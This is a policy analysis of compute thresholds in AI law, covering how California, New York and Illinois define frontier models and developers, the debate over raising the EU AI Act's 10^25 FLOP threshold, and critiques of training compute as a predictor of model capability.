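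New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model differently from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators accepted most of it. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) does the same. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 53 is already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

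The smaller, specialised models in Newsom's veto message fall outside this definition both because they use too little compute and because they are specialised. No state kept the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological data. The California Legislature acknowledged part of the gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose a significant catastrophic risk and might require further legislation.

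### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

The three laws count the compute from the first training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The executive order left open whether this later compute counts. In all three states, a model is a frontier model even if it passes 10^26 only when its post-training is included.

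The law is less clear when a second company does the later work. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The result is still a frontier model, but the duties fall on "frontier developers". In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The second company used only half of that, so it probably isn't a frontier developer, although the European Commission's one-third rule would make it a provider. Illinois's act omits those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition. Because the definition includes the original run, Illinois officials would have a better argument for covering the second company.

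On the same reading, a model can be a frontier model in California and New York even if no company qualifies as its frontier developer. If one company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. That covers most customers but leaves open whether a company that retrains the weights is a frontier developer.

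None of the three definitions mentions distillation. A distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, however much compute went into the model it was distilled from. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of 10^26. The amendment removed this rule, which was the only provision in any of these laws written for small models that acquire their abilities from large ones.

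### What the revenue condition adds

All three laws also define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue does not affect whether a model is a frontier model, but it determines which duties the developer has.

Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million in chip time at the same price and utilisation. Of two possible developers, one had revenue of $300 million last year and the other had $600 million.

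| Law | Developer with $300 million in revenue | Developer with $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered, because of the model's compute and cost | Covered, for the same reason |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | Large developer, because of its spending on compute | Large developer, for the same reason |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

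Under the three current laws, both companies must publish basic facts about the model and report serious safety incidents. Only the company with $600 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the smaller company's duty under SB 53 as a less stringent transparency report. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller company does not face them.

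A company's classification can change without any change to its model. If the smaller developer's revenue reaches $510 million this year, it becomes a large frontier developer in January. It would also become one if a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it, because the laws include the revenue of everyone who controls the developer or is under common control with it. They don't include the revenue of a minority investor without control.

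### Why drafters paired compute with money

The California Legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold alone will serve that aim less well as chip time gets cheaper, because some developers that pass it will have few staff to handle the paperwork. A revenue condition exempts them from the heavier duties.

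SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used training cost for the same purpose. According to A&O Shearman, under the New York bill a model that wasn't distilled had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute to count as a frontier model, and a large developer had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that at least one model had to cost more than $5 million, but any frontier model would have cost that much anyway.

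Revenue is easier to establish than training cost because companies already record it for tax and accounting. The cost of a training run depends on the assumed price of an hour of chip time and on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. But revenue measures how well a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

The change to a revenue test removes some companies from the group of large developers and adds others, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as narrowing the group. A start-up that spends $250 million of its investors' money on a model and earns very little no longer counts as large. But a company with more than $500 million in revenue now counts even if its 10^26 run cost only $70 million, and the original act would have left that company out. The amendment also extended some duties to smaller frontier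 developers, whereas the original act applied only to large ones.

Pairing the compute threshold with a revenue test answers the complaint that the threshold burdens small companies, but it doesn't answer other objections. The start-up in the last example can evidently afford to write a safety framework, yet the laws don't require one until its revenue grows. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the expert report that preceded SB 53, warned that better algorithms, more efficient hardware and distillation may make compute thresholds obsolete. A revenue condition doesn't solve that problem, because it can only remove developers from the stricter class, not bring in models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

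### Who may change the number

No state agency can change 10^26 by itself, as the Government Operations Agency could have done under SB 1047. Each state has an agency that may recommend changes:

| State | Agency | First report due | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | 1 January 2027, then yearly | New definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer |
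| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Any update to the act |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general | 1 January 2029, then yearly | Any update to the act |

Only California requires its agency to review the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature must still adopt any change. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier bill, *SB3312* (2026), would have given a similar review to the state's Department of Innovation and Technology, but the law Illinois enacted allows recommendations without requiring them.

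SB 53 is clearer than the executive order about whether the threshold should rise or fall. The department has to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which means raising the threshold as the leading models grow. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes, and prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate a count of operations before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

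The California Department of Technology accepted comments until 1 June 2026, according to its page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August 2026, a state register of agency reports listed the first report as due but not yet filed (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### No official method of counting

None of the three laws contains a formula, a margin of error or a list of exclusions like the one in the European Commission's guidelines, and no agency in the three states appears to have issued any of these since. The California department repeats the definition on its page and asks for comments on it. New York's office could add such details under its general power to write rules for carrying out the act. The Illinois act has no comparable clause.

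How operations are counted can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer's chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations during pre-training, a quarter of them to recompute activations. The European Commission would exclude the recomputation, leaving 9 × 10^25. The state laws don't exclude it, and the repeated operations are clearly part of the original training run, so the model is probably above the 10^26 threshold.

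The state count may be lower than the Commission's when a developer uses synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the total under the Commission's rules is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating the data comes before the training run and isn't part of it, which would keep the count below 10^26.

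SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals, so outsiders may never learn which counting method a company used. Regulators in New York and Illinois could find out more easily, because large frontier developers there must file a disclosure statement with whatever information the agency requires, which could include the total and how it was calculated. But a developer whose counting method gave a total below 10^26 would not have to file one.

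## The case for raising the EU threshold to 10^26

The 10^25 threshold covered about two models when EU negotiators chose it in December 2023. By mid-2025 it covered more than 30, and the French and German governments wanted it changed. A study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission recommended raising it to 10^26.

### How many models have passed 10^25

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted only "a few" models above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and none above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might also exceed it. Four of the 33 date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 12 from the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates about two new models a month in 2024, slightly more than the list implies.

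The list includes only models that developers have announced, and it leaves out fine-tuned versions of models already listed. But Epoch AI counts OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI built them on another large model. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a base model and its provider's later versions would usually count as one model.

Many of the entries are uncertain. Eight have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the other 25, six are at or below 1.2 × 10^25, so an error of 30% could put them under the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several more from test scores. When it tried that method on models with known compute, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9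 × 10^24.

Secondary reports from spring 2026 give different counts of models above the EU threshold. In April, Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported 12 "notable" models, attributing the count to Epoch AI. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) reported more than 30, a figure taken from another outlet's account of Epoch AI's data.

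| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Which models count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "A few" | Models in Epoch AI's database of large models |
| June 2025 | 33, and 22 possible | Announced models, mostly without later versions of the same base |
| April 2026 | 12 | "Notable" models, according to Tech Jack Solutions |
| May 2026 | More than 30 | Not stated; third-hand report by Tech Jack Solutions |

The total cannot have risen from 12 to 30 in a month, because Epoch AI had already listed 33 a year earlier. The word "notable" does not explain the lower figure either. Epoch AI treats a model as notable if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is greater. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so almost every model above the threshold should qualify. The May figure might be the 2025 total repeated. If developers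 kept releasing two models above the threshold each month after June 2025, the total passed 50 in spring 2026.

### What Erben and colleagues recommend

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials can evaluate each one properly. But they concede in their summary that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models.

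When the study was published in 2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed the study's own target. Only two models on Epoch AI's list had estimated training compute above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

The number would also have gone out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. On that path, the count passed 20 in about August 2026. If investment in the largest training runs levelled off, Epoch AI expected about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment boomed, it expected 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

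The projection assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 18 months of growth. A threshold that kept its December 2023 ratio to the largest runs would have reached 10^26 in mid-2025 and about 10^27 by December 2026. The case for a higher threshold therefore mostly supports changing it regularly, and Erben and colleagues discuss three ways to do so.

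One option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, such as at a tenth of its compute. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, half the current one. The release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in a day. Six listed models had estimates above that figure, compared with two above 10^26. Such jumps make it hard for developers to plan, and a company could try to influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. Following the general growth trend instead of a single model would reduce both problems, but neither version accounts for improvements in algorithms.

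Another way is to review the threshold on fixed dates. The study's summary recommends doing this twice a year, based on the number of models covered, how much more capable recent models have become, and evidence about algorithms. Since training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold set in January has to allow for runs twice as large by July. Training usually takes two to six months, so the threshold could change during a run. To give developers warning, Erben and colleagues would also publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. Developers could still time their releases around the reviews.

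Later in the study, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts. This body could respond to a sudden advance without waiting for the next review, and its staff would build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks. But providers would get less warning of changes, and the body would need enough skilled staff. The two recommendations are compatible if the permanent body also carries out the twice-yearly reviews, which seems to be what the summary intends. Erben and colleagues also suggest an emergency procedure for breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

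Their study is not independent of Epoch AI's counts. Its forecasts use Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, is a co-author.

### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

Erben and colleagues give one reason for a lower threshold, which is that algorithms are improving, and two reasons for a higher one. Society may adapt to a risk, for instance by using other AI models to defend against it, and officials can assess only a limited number of models.

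Whether to raise the threshold depends mainly on its purpose. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, would then take 2.6 × 10^24 in 2026. Over those three years, a threshold meant to cover all models of that ability would have to fall to an eighth of its original level, while one meant to cover only the newest models would have to rise about a hundredfold.

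Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should follow the newest models. Lowering it whenever an ability takes less compute to achieve would, they say, cover many old models, and regulators should first use other tools to deal with abilities that have spread. This position fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is based on comparison with the most advanced models. It fits less well with the Act's concern about harm, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model appears.

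They also describe two developments that could defeat this approach. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training, which would raise abilities with little added compute. Or algorithms might improve faster than compute grows, which would call for a lower threshold and perhaps a cut-off date to exclude old models. They saw no sign of the first but took the second more seriously, because measuring algorithmic progress on the largest models is too expensive for most researchers.

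The argument from society's adaptation is hard to apply because they suggest no way to measure adaptation. The argument from staff numbers is more concrete. They warn that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 by 2026, but their forecasts for the year to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for planning a budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, about one for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

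But the Act makes providers evaluate their own models and does not require the Commission to test every one. Officials could read all the notifications and examine only the models that worry them most. The Commission could also address a staff shortage by hiring. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act.

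These chairs had written the chapter assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They thought the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. In mid-2025, the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, so 10^25 still fitted the chairs' assumption. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model whose estimated training compute exceeded 10^26.

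### What a higher threshold would leave out

The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Epoch AI had no compute figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its highest estimate for any OpenAI model was 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and its highest for any Google model was 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 in 2025 might therefore have removed the presumption from every OpenAI and Google model. This objection has weakened as newer models have used more compute, but a later increase to 10^27 could have the same effect.

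The Commission could still designate a model below a raised threshold, but officials would have to find it without a notification from its provider. The higher the threshold, the more often they would have to do so.

Raising the threshold would matter most for models with published weights. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25, would lose the presumption of systemic risk. A developer can correct or withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards. The developer's assessment before release therefore matters more for these models. A model no longer classified as having systemic risk may also gain the Act's exemption for open-source models, so its provider could drop some of the ordinary documentation.

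Raising the threshold could have an odd side effect for companies that modify such models and cannot estimate the original compute. These companies become providers if their additional training exceeds a third of the threshold for the original model's class. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is now 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model left the systemic-risk class, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a company could become a provider after a hundredth as much additional training, though with lighter duties.

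In 2023, The Future Society and Hacker wanted to lower the threshold to 10^24, a hundredth of what Erben and colleagues propose. Raising the threshold also would not address Google's objection to compute thresholds in general.

Raising the threshold is one of several remedies for covering too many models. The chairs listed it alongside a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capabilities, and enforcement priorities limited to risks from the most advanced models, but they did not say how high the compute threshold should be. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), a summary by a regulatory news service, gives more prominence to a higher compute threshold than their statement does. A deadline for the Commission to decide challenges to the presumption would help providers of outdated models, while providers of newer models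 of the same size would still have to notify.

### What the Commission has done

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria before the duties began to apply that August, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France had a clear interest in the change because Mistral, a French company, was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, and its two models there, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would both have fallen below 10^26.

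Bertuzzi also names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the experts who wanted the threshold revised. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter, so this is probably the same appeal.

The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update to the threshold at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, even though the Commission would depend more on those criteria if it raised the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory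 threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the threshold either. They revised other provisions, such as those on AI literacy and the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. Under Recital 111, the threshold "should be adjusted over time". The Commission must therefore act once a change is necessary, but it largely decides when that is.

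Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object under Article 97, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that period, or earlier if both say they will not object. The process usually takes four to seven months after the draft is published.

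At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest training runs grow about 1.5-fold in three months and more than double in six. A review every six months is feasible, but the objection period for one change could run into the next review. The Commission might avoid this by setting out several future increases, or a formula, in a single delegated act, if its power to "amend the thresholds" allows that.

Until the Commission adopts a delegated act, providers have to plan around 10^25, even if they think the threshold will be higher by the time they release a model.

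## Where lawyers and machine-learning researchers disagreed about a fixed line

The argument over raising 10^25 was about which number to use, but other critics objected to any fixed number. Several of them were computer scientists, and one of the fullest defences of a fixed number appeared in a law journal. Judging by the writers' backgrounds and arguments, though, the dispute was only partly between the two professions.

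### The case for a bright line

Lawyers distinguish bright lines from standards. A bright line depends on one clear fact, such as whether a car exceeds 50 kilometres an hour. Applying a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, takes judgement in each case. The AI Act combines the two. "High-impact capabilities" is a standard, and the Act presumes that a model meets it above a bright line of 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

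*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* emphasises that training compute is objective and that developers can estimate it in advance. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore knows which thresholds it will cross before it pays for the chips. Under a standard alone, it might have to wait for an official to judge the finished model. Two companies with the same total get the same presumption, whichever official handles their files. Checking the total takes fairly little work because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. The parties can still argue about utilisation or which operations count, but they don't have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. These advantages are smallest near the threshold, where a 30% error in the estimate can put a model on either side.

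Any fixed line also catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) gives examples from the American order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold about sixfold without seeming any riskier than its predecessors. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but probably escaped the lower threshold because such sequences were not the main part of its training data. Hooker also warns that a general threshold may penalise multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language. Heim and Koessler would limit the damage from such errors by attaching only light, provisional duties to a measure as crude as compute.

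The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

A fixed line also needs regular updating. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that legal definitions of new technologies have become useless or even counterproductive when regulators updated them too slowly. It cites a survey of US federal agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. This favours the yearly reports in the American state laws over the Commission's duty to act "when necessary", although the states' agencies can only recommend changes.

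Even without a threshold, a judge in a negligence case might treat a model's training compute as one sign that its developer could have foreseen the harm. This would avoid a sudden change in duties at 10^26, but developers would not know in advance how much weight a court would give to compute.

### Compute as a predictor of ability

Hooker argues that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for a model's average error in predicting text, whereas regulators need to know when particular dangerous abilities will appear. Coding ability has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved much more erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires a trained model.

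Smooth progress can produce a sudden jump in test results. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its chance of success on each step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Some researchers attribute sudden abilities to this all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, however, argues that such scores often measure what matters, since an answer to a math problem is either right or wrong. It cites early versions of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The example supports Hooker's point about prediction but also gives regulators a reason to examine the largest models first, since new abilities may appear in them.

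Later evidence gives somewhat more support to compute as a predictor of ability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites research that reduced many benchmark results to a few combined scores. Three such scores accounted for 97% of the variation between models, and ability measured this way rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Compute therefore seems to predict broad ability better than it predicts any one skill. Hobbhahn and colleagues still call the prediction of abilities from scaling laws "elusive".

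Critics also point to small models that outperform large ones, but many of their examples compare parameters, not compute. Hooker notes that Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the smaller model would use as much compute as BLOOM if its developer trained it on 22 times as many tokens.

Hooker's comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B is better evidence, because Llama 3 8B almost certainly achieved better results with less compute. Gupta and colleagues list Falcon's training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to use that much, five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

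Gupta and colleagues use an example from image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a common test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This shows that a specialised model can outperform a larger one at its own task. It is weaker evidence against a threshold for general-purpose models, because UniLSeg would not count as general-purpose.

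Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is accurate for the most advanced models but less so for those below them, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3 70B with about half the compute. Such exceptions matter little if a law is meant to find the few most advanced models, but more if it is meant to cover every model with a given ability.

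Just after President Biden signed the order in 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that they doubted anyone could predict an individual model's risk from compute or any other criterion chosen in advance. They still thought the reports the order required, taken together, could help the government understand the risks.

They also predicted that burdensome reporting would lead some developers to train models just below the threshold. The American order lapsed too early to test this properly. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which shows that many developers had not stayed below it. But all of those models came out before the EU duties began to apply, so they are weak evidence of how developers behave once crossing the threshold brings those duties.

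### Better algorithms

Two works from 2025 give similar rates of algorithmic progress. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold, would take a sixteenth as much, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, in December 2026.

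Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 2.9. Both rates come from research done in 2024 or earlier, so the current pace may differ.

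The figures from Gupta and colleagues are less useful for setting a threshold. They report that image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while the number of operations required fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. But an A100 at peak speed would perform 17.6 billion operations in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the figure must be for processing one image, not for training. Training compute would fall in proportion only if developers processed about the same number of images during training.

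They also write that Pixelfly, a method that leaves out many of a network's connections, reduced training operations by 200% on average. The number of operations can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that the original models needed three times as many operations as the Pixelfly versions.

Supporters of compute rules accept that the rules may weaken over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected progress in hardware and software to erode many of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that the most advanced developers usually reach an ability first, so examining their models gives others time to prepare defences before the same ability becomes cheap. This works only if somebody uses the time, and it doesn't help once a small developer can train a dangerous model below the threshold.

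Another proposed remedy is effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 would count as about 10^25 FLOP at December 2023 efficiency. But the conversion depends on the test used to measure efficiency. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at predicting text and fourfold at programming, regulators would multiply compute used three years later by about 16 under the first test and 64 under the second. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute until researchers agree on how to measure it.

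### Reasoning at run time

A model can improve an answer by reasoning at length before it replies, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. This takes computation but does not change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to training compute. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the method prominent. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a rule of thumb for its effect:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute

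If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute, the formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The research behind the formula supports any value from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, which gives a range from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Even the low end of that range is ten times the EU threshold, although the model's actual training compute is only a tenth of the threshold.

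The formula holds only if the model can make good use of the extra compute. Ord notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. But developers were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI had shown o3 benefiting from 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler predicted that improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger models. That prediction now looks too confident, at least for mathematics and programming, where a model can check its answers and extra reasoning helps most. Their argument holds up better when comparing models from the same period, because larger models can use these methods too.

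Cost limits widespread use of run-time reasoning more than it limits a single misuse. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Making 10,000 attempts of that length at one question takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and five million such questions would take 10^25 FLOP. But a single H100 at 10% utilisation would finish one question in under six hours, for about $10 at Heim and Koessler's rental price.

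Ord points out that counting run-time compute toward the threshold would make the rule depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord considers a rule that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP, and models above 10^24 FLOP whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Officials would then have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, which would make the rule less clear-cut.

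The objection is weaker when developers use long reasoning to produce training data, because the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private data. Ord also wrote when larger pre-training runs were reportedly bringing only modest gains. Total training compute has nevertheless kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used more than 20 times as much as GPT-4, so long reasoning has not simply replaced larger training runs.

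### The same words with different meanings

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 study and credit post-training with a five- to twentyfold gain. Hooker cites the same study but credits "inference-time compute", meaning computation after training. Hooker's category also includes training a small model on data from a larger one, which the AI Act partly counts. The complaint that training compute leaves out these methods therefore applies more to the pre-training count Heim and Koessler prefer than to the Act's cumulative total.

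The word "model" raises a similar problem. Many products pass a question through several models, and Hooker asks whether a threshold applies to each model or to all of them together. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, describes six open models that together beat GPT-4o on one test. Harned stresses that each of the six was below 10^26 FLOP, but no developer had reported that GPT-4o was above it either. The example is better evidence that a rule for individual models can miss what they can do together.

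Hooker found it unclear whether to count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones, and recommended counting all the FLOP. If "all" means the operations actually performed, this agrees with counting the active parameters for each token. Different tokens go to different experts, so the total for the run includes the training of every expert.

The executive order used "theoretical maximum" for the peak speed of a cluster. Hooker first defines theoretical FLOP similarly, as the most that a processor can perform, but then writes that leaving out some of a model's connections lowers theoretical FLOP. Leaving them out lowers a count based on the model's design but doesn't change the chip's peak speed.

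Harned gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 FLOPs, leaving out "per second". If that were a total, it would be a millionth of the threshold for models, and a single A100 would reach it in less than four days. Harned also says the 10^26 threshold applied only to training on such a cluster, which was true of the provision on foreign cloud customers but not of the main reporting duty.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines resolved many of Hooker's questions about how to count compute, including how to treat synthetic data and merged models. The American state laws still leave most of these questions open. Clearer definitions do not solve the problem that better algorithms and run-time reasoning can make a model more capable without more training compute.

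### How far the professions were opposed

The main defences of compute thresholds come from both fields. Heim trained as a computer engineer and Koessler as a lawyer, and Heim also co-wrote the law journal article, so the two works are not independent. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) call compute thresholds "an effective tool" but want a capable body to update them regularly and other tools to supplement them.

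The critics also include both computer scientists and lawyers. Hooker is a computer scientist who led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes much the same case and draws on Hooker's essay, so it adds little independent support. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani are also computer scientists, but they saw some value in the reports. Gupta and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, include Janet Napolitano, a lawyer and former US Secretary of Homeland Security. Harned wrote for a law firm's clients, and the article lists several ways around the thresholds.

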